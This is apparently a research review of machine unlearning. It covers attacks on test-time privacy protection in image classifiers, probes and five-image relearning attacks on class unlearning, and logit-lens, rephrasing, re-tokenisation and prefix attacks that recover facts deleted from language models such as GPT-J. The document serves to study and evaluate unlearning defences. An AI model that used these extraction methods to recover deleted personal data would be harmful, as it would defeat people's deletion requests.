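Ashiq and colleagues tried three attacks that make small changes to the protected image to raise the model's confidence. The first adds random noise. The second uses the public weights to compute whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value should raise the confidence, and takes one step in that direction. The third takes 40 or more smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit. The table shows confidence distance for the largest changes they tried.

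| Data and network | Limit per pixel | Before attack | Noise | One step | Many steps | Correct before / after many steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 8/255 | 0.037 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.632 | 71 / 41 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 8/255 | 0.070 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.638 | 28 / 54 |
| KMNIST, ResNet18 | 8/255 | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 0.520 | 50 / 55 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 2/255 | 0.289 | 0.519 | 0.613 | 0.640 | 40 / 53 |
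| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 2/255 | 0.377 | 0.301 | 0.397 | 0.408 | 60 / 32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 2/255 | 0.270 | 0.336 | 0.407 | 0.425 | 55 / 32 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 2/255 | 0.298 | 0.276 | 0.421 | 0.468 | 48 / 11 |

(For the noise attack, the number in the second column is the variance.)

On MNIST and SVHN, the strongest attack restored most of the lost confidence. Ashiq and colleagues respond that the adversary usually ends up "confidently wrong". This is a poor defence by their own account of the harm, since the melanoma prediction was also confidently wrong and they reject training the model to misclassify because a wrong label can hurt someone. The noise result for SVHN may matter most in practice, since an image can pick up noise without an adversary.

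The two gradient attacks are also weaker than they could be. They increase log Σ exp(z_j), a smooth approximation of the largest logit, but this quantity can rise without changing the probabilities if all the logits rise by the same amount. On the original CIFAR-100 model, the one-step attack lowered confidence distance from 0.906 to 0.587 with a limit of 1/255. An attack that maximised the top probability directly would be a better test.

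In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in unlearning. Even when an unlearned model is certified as statistically close to a retrained one, the two may disagree on slightly altered images. On CIFAR-10, small changes to the images revealed leftover knowledge of more than 7% of the forget set.

Ashiq and colleagues also checked what an adversary would get by submitting the test image closest in pixel values to the protected one. On CIFAR-10, the protected ResNet50 classified 90% of these images correctly, with a confidence distance of 0.700. This is good for the model's other users, but the closest image by pixel values may show something quite different from the protected image.

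### Attacks that alter the weights

None of these attacks changes the model. Ashiq and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning the protected network or training a new last layer on its features, both of which are obvious attacks when the weights are public.

The training records suggest that fine-tuning would restore a large network's confidence on protected images. When the method was applied to a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, confidence distance fell to 0.131 after 30 epochs, with a test accuracy of 85.3%. By epoch 100, accuracy had recovered to 94.0%, but confidence distance had risen back to 0.665, even though training still included the entropy loss. An attacker who fine-tuned on ordinary images would leave that loss out, so confidence would probably return at least as fast. In ResNet8, a much smaller network, confidence distance didn't rebound in this way and finished at 0.245, with test accuracy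 at its original level.

Work on removing whole classes suggests that replacing the model's head is also a threat. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) brought accuracy on forgotten classes to zero by changing only the last layer, and *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) used new probes to recover forgotten classes from the features of several unlearned models. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that a little more training could restore a model's recognition of a forgotten face.

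Suppression would be enough for test-time privacy if the adversary had to use the model as released, because the aim is to withhold a confident answer, not to erase the underlying information. It could stop an insurer that automatically screens thousands of photographs with the standard download. But the paper's adversary can edit the weights, and the experiments don't show that the protection survives such edits. This adversary could also use an earlier copy of the model or train another classifier, since the retrained networks were confident about the same images.

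A uniform prediction can harm the person it is meant to protect. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest institution can lower a model's confidence for certain people and then use that uncertainty as an excuse to deny them a service. Uniform predictions can also reveal which images are protected, although Ashiq and colleagues don't count membership inference as a harm.

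## Forgetting a class in an image classifier

Class unlearning removes a whole category from an image classifier, so that a network trained on ten kinds of object behaves as if it had never been trained on one of them, such as aeroplanes. The usual tests measure accuracy on the forgotten class, which should fall to zero, and on the retained classes, which should stay the same.

### Random labels as a uniform target

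One of the simplest methods gives each image of the forgotten class a random label and fine-tunes the classifier on the relabelled images. If all K labels are equally likely, the average loss on an image is −(1/K) Σ log p_i, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the prediction p. Random-label training is therefore a noisy way of minimising KL(U ‖ p).

The implementations in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* and *Unlearning's Blind Spots* draw labels only from the retained classes. If the forgotten class is c, the average loss is then

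−(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{i≠c} log p_i,

which is lowest when class c has probability zero and every other class has 1/(K − 1). With ten classes, this target has an entropy of log 9 ≈ 2.20 nats, slightly below the maximum of 2.30. The small change has a large effect on accuracy. A nearly uniform prediction over all ten classes can still rank the right one first, as the protected digit classifier did for 71% of its images. Leaving out the true label pushes the right class below all the others, so accuracy can fall to 0%.

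The equivalence holds only on average over many draws. If every image keeps the same random label through a long training run, a large network can memorise those labels and become confidently wrong instead of uncertain.

A related method, Bad Teacher, replaces the random labels with the predictions of an untrained network, which are usually close to uniform. *RULER* (2026) describes a version for tabular data. It freezes a randomly initialised network as the teacher, then trains a copy of the original model to match the teacher on the forget set and the true labels on the remaining data. The resulting model passed the output tests at all three forget-set sizes.

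### Linear probes and the retrained control

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues tested whether such methods remove a class from the features or only from the output. They made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 forget one class, and repeated this for each of the ten classes. They then froze the network up to its last layer and trained a linear probe on its features, using training data that included all 5,000 labelled images of the forgotten class.

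The comparison includes SalUn and SCRUB. SalUn also usually trains on random labels, but it updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retained data and differ from them on the forget set. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes.

| Model | Output, CIFAR-10, one class (%) | Probe, CIFAR-10, one class (%) | Probe, CIFAR-100, one class (%) | Probe, CIFAR-100, ten classes (%) |
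|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 |

On CIFAR-10, random-label training lowered output accuracy from 94.0% to zero but probe accuracy only to 92.5%. A probe also reached 77.4% on a network that had never seen the class (last row), so high probe accuracy does not by itself show that information learned from the class survived. To tell cats, dogs and trucks apart, a network has to compute features such as fur, legs and wheels, and these also help to separate horses from everything else. *Forgotten but Recognizable* gives a similar example with three-dimensional shapes, in which a piano's nearest neighbours were all pianos in the features of a model retrained without pianos.

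Only the excess over the retrained model therefore suggests that a network has retained information about the class. For random labels on CIFAR-10, the excess is 15.1 points. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) calls this difference the "forgetting gap". *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) makes a similar comparison but replaces accuracy with mutual information, summed over the network's layers. It scales the result so that the retrained model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. A negative score means that unlearning removed more information than retraining did. Applying the same scaling to Gao and colleagues' probe accuracies gives −0.15 for SCRUB and 0.91 for random labels, which means that random-label training lowered probe accuracy about a tenth as much as retraining did.

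For a single CIFAR-100 class, by contrast, the retrained model's probe accuracy was 85.2%, higher than the original model's 75.0% and 6.2 points above the figure for random labels. The retrained network never saw this class, but the score is measured only on images of the class, so it doesn't fall when the probe wrongly assigns retained images to it. The retrained network has fitted its own training images closely, so their features probably differ from those of any new image, and the probe can learn to assign unfamiliar-looking features to the forgotten class. Consistent with this, the probe was less accurate on the retained classes than the network's own output, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.3 points on CIFAR-10.

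The CIFAR-100 result reverses under another measure, in which Gao and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean feature vector. For the single forgotten class, this rule was right 87.2% of the time after random-label training, compared with 70.4% for the retrained model and 75.0% for the original. With only five classes tested and 100 test images in each, neither result is very reliable. The ten-class experiment is better evidence. In that experiment, random labels had an excess of 11.1 points by the probe and 19.0 points by the nearest mean.

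Retraining several times shows how much of a difference in scores could be due to chance. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) trained five networks on MNIST without the digit 3. After relearning, they scored between 0.94 and 0.96, while the random-label model scored 0.985. On another recovery test, the retrained networks scored between 0.47 and 0.71, and the random-label model scored 0.965. The random-label model also scored above the retrained range on both tests with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

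Starting from a pretrained network can make the comparison almost useless. Gao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo dataset. The probe reached 98.2% on the original model, 98.6% after random-label training and 97.7% on the control, which they had fine-tuned from the same pretrained network without the forgotten class. The pretrained features already separate the classes so well that the probe can hardly score higher on an unlearned model than on the control.

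### How one row of weights can hide a class

The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class, and an image's score for a class is the dot product of that row with the image's feature vector. When a network trains until it fits its training images almost perfectly, the features and rows tend towards an arrangement known as neural collapse, in which all images of a class have nearly the same features, the class means are equally far apart, and each row points in the direction of its class's mean.

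When ten classes have fully collapsed, with features measured from their overall average and each class mean scaled to length 1, the dot product of any two different means is −1/9. If each row of weights is 10 times its class's mean, an image of an aeroplane scores 10 for "aeroplane" and about −1.1 for each of the other classes.

Reversing the sign of only the aeroplane row gives an aeroplane image a score of −10 for its own class and leaves its score for each of the other nine at −1.1. The softmax then gives those nine classes equal probabilities and gives "aeroplane" a probability of about 0.000015, which is almost exactly the random-label target. Predictions for images in the retained classes barely change. A cat image's score for "aeroplane" rises from −1.1 to 1.1, but its score for "cat" is still 10, so the probability of "cat" falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9997. The features of every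 image are unchanged.

Gao and colleagues call the result "feature-classifier misalignment". They prove that it is optimal for a version of gradient ascent if the original network has collapsed and its features stay fixed. The best classifier row for the forgotten class then points directly away from that class's mean, while the other rows tilt slightly towards it. They say a similar argument applies to random labels. In their trained networks, the forgotten class's row moved away from its class mean, and the other rows stayed close to their own class means.

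Real unlearning can change the features too, but the objective does little to change them once the output is right. As a random-label model forgot aeroplanes, its output accuracy on them fell to zero within a few steps, while its probe accuracy hardly changed throughout. The same happened in the toy model with one hidden coordinate when its readout weights reached zero before the coordinate did.

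Gao and colleagues then applied random-label training to the last layer alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others, compared with 92.9% on the others after training the whole network. With ten CIFAR-100 classes forgotten, accuracy was 2.3% on those classes and 74.1% on the rest, compared with 0% and 72.2% after training the whole network. A method that leaves the features unchanged can therefore pass the usual tests, even though a probe would do exactly as well as on the original model.

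### Tying the classifier to the features

To stop the last layer from turning away from the features, Gao and colleagues replace it with a class-mean-feature classifier, whose rows are the mean feature vectors of the classes, centred and scaled to length 1. They recompute these rows at the start of each epoch and keep them frozen while they train the rest of the network with the unlearning loss. The network can no longer lower the loss by reversing a row, so it has to change the features.

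With random labels on CIFAR-10, this lowered probe accuracy from 92.5% to 85.7%, still 8.4 points above the retrained model. It also made the failure visible in the unlearned model's own output, which was right on 80.7% of the forgotten class, because the rebuilt row recognises the class as long as its features form a cluster. Accuracy on the retained classes was 94.3%.

Gao and colleagues write that the methods they modified in this way consistently have lower probe accuracy than the retrained model. In their results, this is true of random labels in only two of six settings, both of which involve forgetting a single class. It is true in all six for UNSIR, which first damages the network with noise designed to maximise its error on the forgotten class and then repairs it on retained data. On CIFAR-10, UNSIR with the class-mean classifier had a probe accuracy of 31.2%, an output accuracy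 of 12.9% and a retained accuracy of 91.8%.

A score of 31.2% is better than 77.4% if the goal is to make the class hard to recognise. But a network that had never seen the class would separate it better than that, so the low score is a sign that someone removed the class on purpose.

### Restoring a class from five images

A probe trained on 5,000 labelled images is a demanding test of the features but not a realistic attack. Ha, Park and Yoon developed a much cheaper one in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, the prototypical relearning attack. The attacker needs the model's weights and a few images of the forgotten class. The attack averages the images' feature vectors, scales the average to length 1 and mixes it with the class's old row of weights w:

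w* = α × (scaled average) + (1 − α) × w.

The method involves no training. Ha and colleagues used five images per class and chose α so that accuracy on the retained classes fell by at most one percentage point, which would make the change hard for the model's owner to notice.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) later ran the same attack, including on a retrained control model for each forgotten class. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes after the attack.

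| Model | Ha and colleagues: CIFAR-10, one class (%) | Ha and colleagues: CIFAR-100, ten classes (%) | Dehghani and colleagues: CIFAR-10, one class (%) | Dehghani and colleagues: CIFAR-100, one class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.7 | 44.6 | 10.5 | 39.6 |
| Random labels | 64.1 | 30.2 | 41.5 | 58.2 |
| SalUn | 95.3 | 11.7 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| Bad Teacher | not tested | not tested | 70.9 | 88.3 |

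In Ha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, five images raised the random-label model's accuracy from 0.8% to 64.1%, but they also raised the retrained model's accuracy from zero to 58.7%, so the excess is only 5.4 points. SalUn's excess of 36.6 points is much stronger evidence that the features kept information about the forgotten class. The low CIFAR-100 figures for random labels and SalUn don't show that these methods resist the attack, because Ha and colleagues ran both without any retained data, and accuracy on the retained training images had already fallen from almost 100% to about 23%.

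Dehghani and colleagues found a larger excess for random labels, 31.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.6 on CIFAR-100. Part of the CIFAR-10 excess existed before the attack, because their random-label models still classified 12.8% of the forgotten images correctly. Bad Teacher had the largest excess, about 60 points on CIFAR-10 and 49 on CIFAR-100, although its accuracy on the forgotten images was close to zero before the attack.

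The two CIFAR-10 controls, 58.7% and 10.5%, are far apart even though the attack and architecture are the same. Ha and colleagues tested forgetting on one randomly chosen class, while Dehghani and colleagues averaged over all ten, but the choice of α may matter even more. When Ha and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.6, the attack's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 2.2% on the retrained model, but only from 97.4% to 76.2% on SalUn. With α at 0.6, the old row contributes 40% of the new one, so the comparison no longer depends on the features alone.

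Dehghani and colleagues also designed an audit that uses no images, so it can't teach the model the class from real examples. It draws random feature vectors from a normal distribution and records which retained class the model assigns to each. The vectors classified most confidently keep their assigned class, and those classified least confidently are labeled as the forgotten class. The audit then fine-tunes only the last layer on these examples. On CIFAR-10, this restored accuracy on the forgotten class to 71.6% for random labels and 96.2% for Bad Teacher. The retrained models reached 32.7%, so results from this audit also need to be compared with a control.

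Bad Teacher's features suggest why imitating an untrained network can backfire. In one case, the images of the forgotten class still formed a tight cluster, and the audit raised accuracy on them from 0% to 99.8%. A uniform or nearly uniform target is the same for every forgotten image, so the network can meet it by giving all of them the same features, which creates a cluster that is easy to find again. This may also be why random labels raised the nearest-mean accuracy on the single CIFAR-100 class above the original model's.

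Random-label training can leave a class hard to relearn. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on five forgotten images and checked whether test accuracy on the class reached 90%. Seven of ten retrained models reached it, after 44 to 48 epochs, but none of the three models unlearned with Amnesiac, a random-label method, did. Amnesiac had also drastically changed the features for the forgotten class. Their similarity to retrained models' features was 0.09, where 1 means the same geometry, compared with 0.58 for the original model and about 0.80 between retrained models. Yet a probe reached 92.5% on Gao and colleagues' random-label models, against 77.4% on the retrained one, so a class that is hard to relearn from five images may still be easy for a probe to identify when it has thousands.

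Ha and colleagues' own defence, Spotter, breaks up the cluster by adding a loss on the average cosine similarity between the features of forgotten images. The attack then recovered only 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy on the retained training images barely fell. These scores are strong evidence that Spotter resists an attacker with a handful of images, but the attack works only if the average of the class's features is useful. A probe trained on thousands of labelled images could still find a class whose features lie in several places.

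Spotter's scores are also far below the retrained model's, but Ha and colleagues don't treat retraining as the standard. They want to stop a model from recognising a class or quickly relearning it, whatever the source of that ability. Their face-recognition experiment shows that retraining doesn't always achieve this. They retrained a network without any photographs of 500 people, which fully removed those people's data. Five photographs of each person were then enough for it to recognise them 78.9% of the time, since a good face recogniser can learn almost any new face. With Spotter, the figure was 7.1%.

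## Deleting single facts from GPT-J

A language model may have learned someone's phone number from texts that nobody can list, and the question that elicits it can be harmless. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) therefore treated deletion as removing one answer to one question. They edited the weights directly because a model trained only to refuse still contains the answer. One of their losses maximises entropy inside the network as well as at its output. Their main test model, GPT-J, has six billion parameters and is long out of date, but researchers have since found similar leaks in newer models.

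### Twenty guesses

In their threat model, the attacker wants the answer y to a question x and runs some procedure on the model that produces a set C of B candidate answers. The attack succeeds if y is anywhere in the set. Over N facts,

AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σ 1[y_i ∈ C_i],

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is among the candidates and 0 otherwise. Patil and colleagues give three reasons for allowing more than one guess. An attacker may be able to check guesses, as with a password, or act on all of them at once, for example by harassing someone at every candidate email address. The person who asked for the deletion may also object if their address reliably appears on a short list. The main experiments use B = 20.

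The paper doesn't report how often 20 guesses would succeed without the model. Many of its facts come from CounterFact, a collection of statements to complete, such as one about a person's mother tongue. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 CounterFact statements of 10 kinds, which had only 204 different answers, or about 20 for each kind. Someone who listed the 20 most common answers for mother tongues would probably include the right one most of the time. The success rates can still rank deletion methods, but they don't measure how much a model has retained.

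### ROME and MEMIT

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The editing method ROME (rank-one model editing) treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory. A vector k that represents the subject of the statement goes in, and a vector Wk with information about the subject comes out. ROME searches for a new output v* that makes the rest of the model satisfy a chosen loss, and then changes the matrix to

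W′ = W + (v* − Wk) uᵀ, with uᵀk = 1.

The input k now produces v*. For any other input k′, the edit adds (v* − Wk)(uᵀk′), so if a different wording leads to an input with uᵀk′ = 0.4, only 40% of the change applies.

Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time from GPT-J, using ROME and MEMIT separately. ROME edits layer 6 of 28. MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts and spreads the change over several layers, here 5 to 7. The other weights don't change, so any information they contain about the fact remains.

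### Reading a prediction from the middle of the network

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, turns the hidden state at any layer into a next-token distribution by applying the model's own readout. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and E the output matrix, the distribution is

D^(ℓ) = softmax(E · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)),

where LayerNorm rescales the hidden state. In edited models, the deleted answer often ranked high at intermediate layers and disappeared only at the end.

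Two of the extraction attacks use these distributions, so they need access to the model's activations:

- The *head-projection attack* collects the most likely tokens at several layers. For GPT-J, it takes the top four at each of layers 17 to 21.
- The *probability-delta attack* looks at the change between consecutive layers, D^(ℓ+1) − D^(ℓ). It takes the two tokens that rise most at each of ten layers.

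The third attack only queries the model, sampling five answers to each of four paraphrases of the question. Patil and colleagues made the paraphrases by running a paraphrasing model on the complete statement, keeping the results that ended with the answer, and cutting the answer off. A data owner checking a deletion could do this, but an attacker who doesn't know the answer would need another way to choose paraphrases.

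### Three deletion losses

The simplest loss, fact erasure, lowers p(y|x), the output probability of the right answer. It does not directly constrain the distributions at earlier layers.

The margin-based loss, which the paper calls the head-projection defence, applies to a set of layers L:

(1/|L|) Σ_ℓ max(0, D_answer^(ℓ) − D_k^(ℓ) + m).

D_answer is the answer's probability, D_k is the k-th highest probability at that layer, and m is the margin. A layer's term reaches zero once D_answer is at least m below D_k. The loss doesn't penalise clues to the answer, so a model could satisfy it by demoting "Spain" while still ranking "Madrid" first.

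The max-entropy defence instead maximises

−(1/|L|) Σ_ℓ Σ_y D_y^(ℓ) log D_y^(ℓ),

the average entropy over the layers, where y runs over the whole vocabulary. For GPT-J, L contains layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28. This loss discourages every confident guess, including clues. It also doesn't contain the answer, so a provider could apply it without knowing the secret.

Changing only the last layer of an image classifier can make its output nearly uniform. ROME can't do this because it leaves the output matrix E fixed, so the edit has to change the hidden states to flatten the distributions. The loss requires this only for the prompt used in the edit.

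### What the attacks recovered

Patil and colleagues kept only facts with one-token answers to which GPT-J gave a probability of at least 0.02. This left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, a set of short questions and answers based on Wikipedia. They repeated the CounterFact tests on two other models. Each table cell gives attack success with B = 20 for fact erasure / the margin loss / maximum entropy.

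| Model, editor and data | Head projection (%) | Probability delta (%) | Rephrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 22.2 / 4.4 / 1.7 | 25.4 / 20.3 / 2.4 | 22.8 / 27.8 / 27.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 39.2 / 19.4 / 34.2 | 46.2 / 38.3 / 39.0 | 34.1 / 42.8 / 50.8 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 41.4 / 31.3 / 2.9 | 43.8 / 56.8 / 2.4 | 15.6 / 18.5 / 18.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 42.5 / 53.5 / 39.9 | 42.1 / 72.5 / 38.1 | 22.2 / 28.2 / 29.7 |
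| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | 35.6 / 6.3 / 6.3 | 40.9 / 41.4 / 41.4 | 6.1 / 5.6 / 4.7 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 55.6 / 21.0 / 21.9 | 41.7 / 41.3 / 61.3 | 17.7 / 18.0 / 18.1 |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME, CounterFact | 15.9 / 3.4 / 3.1 | 26.0 / 4.7 / 4.6 | 51.4 / 55.1 / 52.9 |

With ROME on GPT-J, maximum entropy nearly defeated both logit-lens attacks. The head-projection attack uses only the ranking of tokens, so its success rate of 1.7% means the answer was usually no longer among the top four. Maximum entropy also did no more damage than fact erasure, as accuracy on CounterFact statements with the same relation and answer fell by 6.3 points, compared with 8.7 for erasure.

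The attack might succeed more often on a model that never learned the fact, because such a model would still rank common languages highly when prompted for a language.

Patil and colleagues call the probability-delta attack "unforeseen" because they designed neither defence against it, but the defended layers include all ten at which they had tuned the attack. If the distributions at those layers are nearly flat, the differences between them are small too, which probably explains much of the fall in the attack's success rate from 25.4% to 2.4%. The same choice of layers didn't help on GPT2-XL, though, where the attack still succeeded 41.4% of the time. The margin and entropy losses also have identical scores on GPT2-XL, to two decimal places, for both logit-lens attacks, which is surprising for two different losses.

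MEMIT gives much worse results on GPT-J, with the head-projection attack succeeding 34.2% of the time on CounterFact. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading the edit over several layers may make it more vulnerable, or that MEMIT makes weaker edits. Their "rewrite score", which for this loss is the share of the answer's original probability that the edit removed, supports the second explanation. GPT-J has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform output would give each one a probability of 0.00002. Every answer had a probability of at least 0.02 before the edit, so a uniform output would remove at least 99.9% of it. ROME's entropy edits removed 99.7% on CounterFact and MEMIT's removed 96.4%, so for at least some facts MEMIT left the output far from uniform. Weaker edits can't be the whole explanation, because ROME removed only 90.7% on zsRE and the logit-lens attacks still almost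 always failed.

### Other wordings and other readouts

Rephrased questions recovered 27.9% of the CounterFact answers after entropy editing with ROME, slightly more than after fact erasure. In an appendix, Patil and colleagues report that they also tried to maximise entropy by constrained fine-tuning, but the rewrite score was zero and accuracy elsewhere didn't change, so the model was effectively unedited. It therefore provides a baseline for the attacks without deletion, with head projection finding the answer 99.3% of the time and rephrasing 75.8%. From this baseline, ROME's entropy edit lowered head-projection success by 98% but rephrasing success by only 63%. With MEMIT, rephrasing success fell by a third.

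A possible reason, based on the formula for W′, is that the edit fully replaces the output only for the input k. Another wording can produce a different input, whose output changes less. The rest of the network is unchanged and can still produce the old answer.

Patil and colleagues tried to block the rephrasing attack by deleting the answer for five paraphrases of each fact at once, using fact erasure rather than a maximum-entropy objective. With ROME on CounterFact, the attack still succeeded 29.3% of the time. The defence worked only when the attack used exactly the same paraphrases. More aggressive editing lowered the attack's success rate, but accuracy on neighbouring facts then fell by 27.8 points.

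The logit-lens results have a similar limitation. The entropy loss trains the model against one fixed readout, and both logit-lens attacks use that same readout, which is like testing a representation with the adversary it was trained against instead of a new one. The hidden state may still contain the answer in a form that the output matrix turns into only tiny differences between tokens. A probe trained separately at each layer could learn to amplify those differences.

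Researchers still use the logit lens as evidence of erasure. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a large drop in the answer's logit-lens probability at an intermediate layer as confirmation that the knowledge is gone and not just suppressed at the output. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the logit lens did not recover the forgotten knowledge at any layer in one group of unlearned models, but fine-tuning on a few examples from or related to the forget set restored it.

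### Later attacks on edited models

Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They deleted answers to 500 image questions using small edits to one layer. This time the margin loss was clearly better than maximum entropy:

| Attack (B = 20) | Fact erasure (%) | Margin loss (%) | Maximum entropy (%) |
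|---|---|---|---|
| Head projection | 30.0 | 3.6 | 18.5 |
| Head projection after fine-tuning on unrelated data | 41.2 | 12.1 | 25.3 |
| Rephrased question and altered image | 45.5 | 15.7 | 43.1 |

The entropy edits may again have been incomplete, since they removed 88.3% of the answer's probability, compared with 99.9% for the margin loss. They also lowered accuracy on related images by 12 points, compared with 0.7 for the margin loss. The earlier advantage of maximum entropy on GPT-J therefore doesn't generalise to other models and editing methods.

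Both studies use ordinary facts as stand-ins for private ones. *REVS* (2024) instead removed email addresses and social security numbers from GPT-J by lowering the rank of their tokens. For the social security numbers, it reports near-perfect resistance to two logit-lens attacks and an attack that perturbs the prompt. An attacker is unlikely to guess such a number in a few attempts, so these results avoid the guessing problem in CounterFact.

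Most of the other recent work tests edits that replace a fact with a false one rather than flatten the prediction. Replacement is a weaker form of deletion. When Patil and colleagues used ROME to insert a false answer, head projection still recovered the true one for 99.2% of the CounterFact facts. Results from the newer attacks therefore don't show how well entropy edits would resist them, but some of these attacks exploit features that both kinds of edit share.

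In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues reversed ROME edits without knowing which fact had changed. They split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices and removed the strongest few, which tend to contain the edit. This restored the original next-token prediction for up to 80% of edits on GPT-J and 94% on GPT2-XL. An entropy edit made with ROME also adds a single rank-one matrix to one layer, so the same attack might reverse it. But the attack depends on the edit being strong enough to stand out from the rest of the matrix, and flattening a prediction may take a smaller change than making a false answer almost certain.

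Holmov and colleagues trained one mask that zeroes 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited matrix. On edits not used to train the mask, the masked models ranked the old answer above the new one 68% to 82% of the time. Their top prediction matched the original model's 60% to 78% of the time, which is stronger evidence because a model with no information about either answer might still rank the old one higher about half the time. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts by making later attention layers focus too heavily on the edited signal.

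Deleted facts can be recovered without changing the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained 16 input vectors to place before any question. They trained on 1,000 edited facts and tested on another 1,000, so the prefix could not just contain the test answers. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80% of the test facts, compared with 49% for a prefix of ordinary text. On GPT-J with MEMIT, the trained prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution (the change in the matrix multiplied by the matrix's input) by 87%. This fits the explanation for rephrasing, but the contribution shrank about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover.

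The 80% probably overstates how many facts came back. In a separate test of the unedited GPT-J, only 19.5% of continuations began with the right answer, so many of the matching predictions may have been wrong or generic from the start. The prefix also improved recall in unedited models, so part of its effect is to help a model answer factual questions in general.

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that an even smaller change to the input can recover the old answer. The attack keeps the wording identical and only splits the text into different tokens, for example dividing "phone number" in the middle of its words. It needs neither the original model nor any training, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it. Across five models and six editing and unlearning methods, 38.6% of the alternative splits produced the old answer despite the modification. When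 the attack collected the most frequent answers over many splits, the old answer was among the top five 74.5% of the time, which counts as success at B = 5 in the 2023 threat model. Adding the splits that produced the old answer to the edit made the attack less effective but changed more of the neighbouring knowledge, the same trade-off that aggressive editing had shown on GPT-J.

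## Forgetting invented authors by maximising next-token entropy

Someone who asks a company to forget them probably wants more than one answer deleted. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such requests that uses invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. The prompts specified details such as each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, because an early batch without them had mostly produced authors born in the 1970s whose book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers". Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on all 4,000 pairs raised the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1.

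The model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the forget sets forget01, forget05 and forget10) and still answer questions about the others. The authors appear nowhere else, so a copy of Llama fine-tuned on only the remaining authors can serve as the retrained model. The benchmark also includes questions about real authors and world facts, to check whether unlearning damages other knowledge. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) still uses all three forget sets.

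TOFU's own measure of forgetting starts from the truth ratio, which compares five wrong answers with a paraphrase of the right one:

R = [(1/5) Σ P(wrong answer i)^(1/length)] / P(right answer)^(1/length).

The exponents correct for the length of each answer, and a low R means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the values of R over the forget set for the unlearned and retrained models. Its p-value is called the "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 means that the test finds no significant difference between the two models.

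### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent minimises log p(y|x), the log-probability of the right answer y to a question x. For a single token with probability p, the gradient on its logit is 1 − p. This is small when p is high and approaches 1 as p falls, so the gradient is largest for tokens that the model has already forgotten. The loss also has no minimum. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result "catastrophic collapse" in *Negative Preference Optimization*. On forget01, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply. With longer training, models unlearned this way tend to repeat words or produce gibberish.

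Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (p_θ / p_0)^β),

where p_θ is the current probability of the whole answer and p_0 its probability under the original model. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by

W = 2 p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_0^β).

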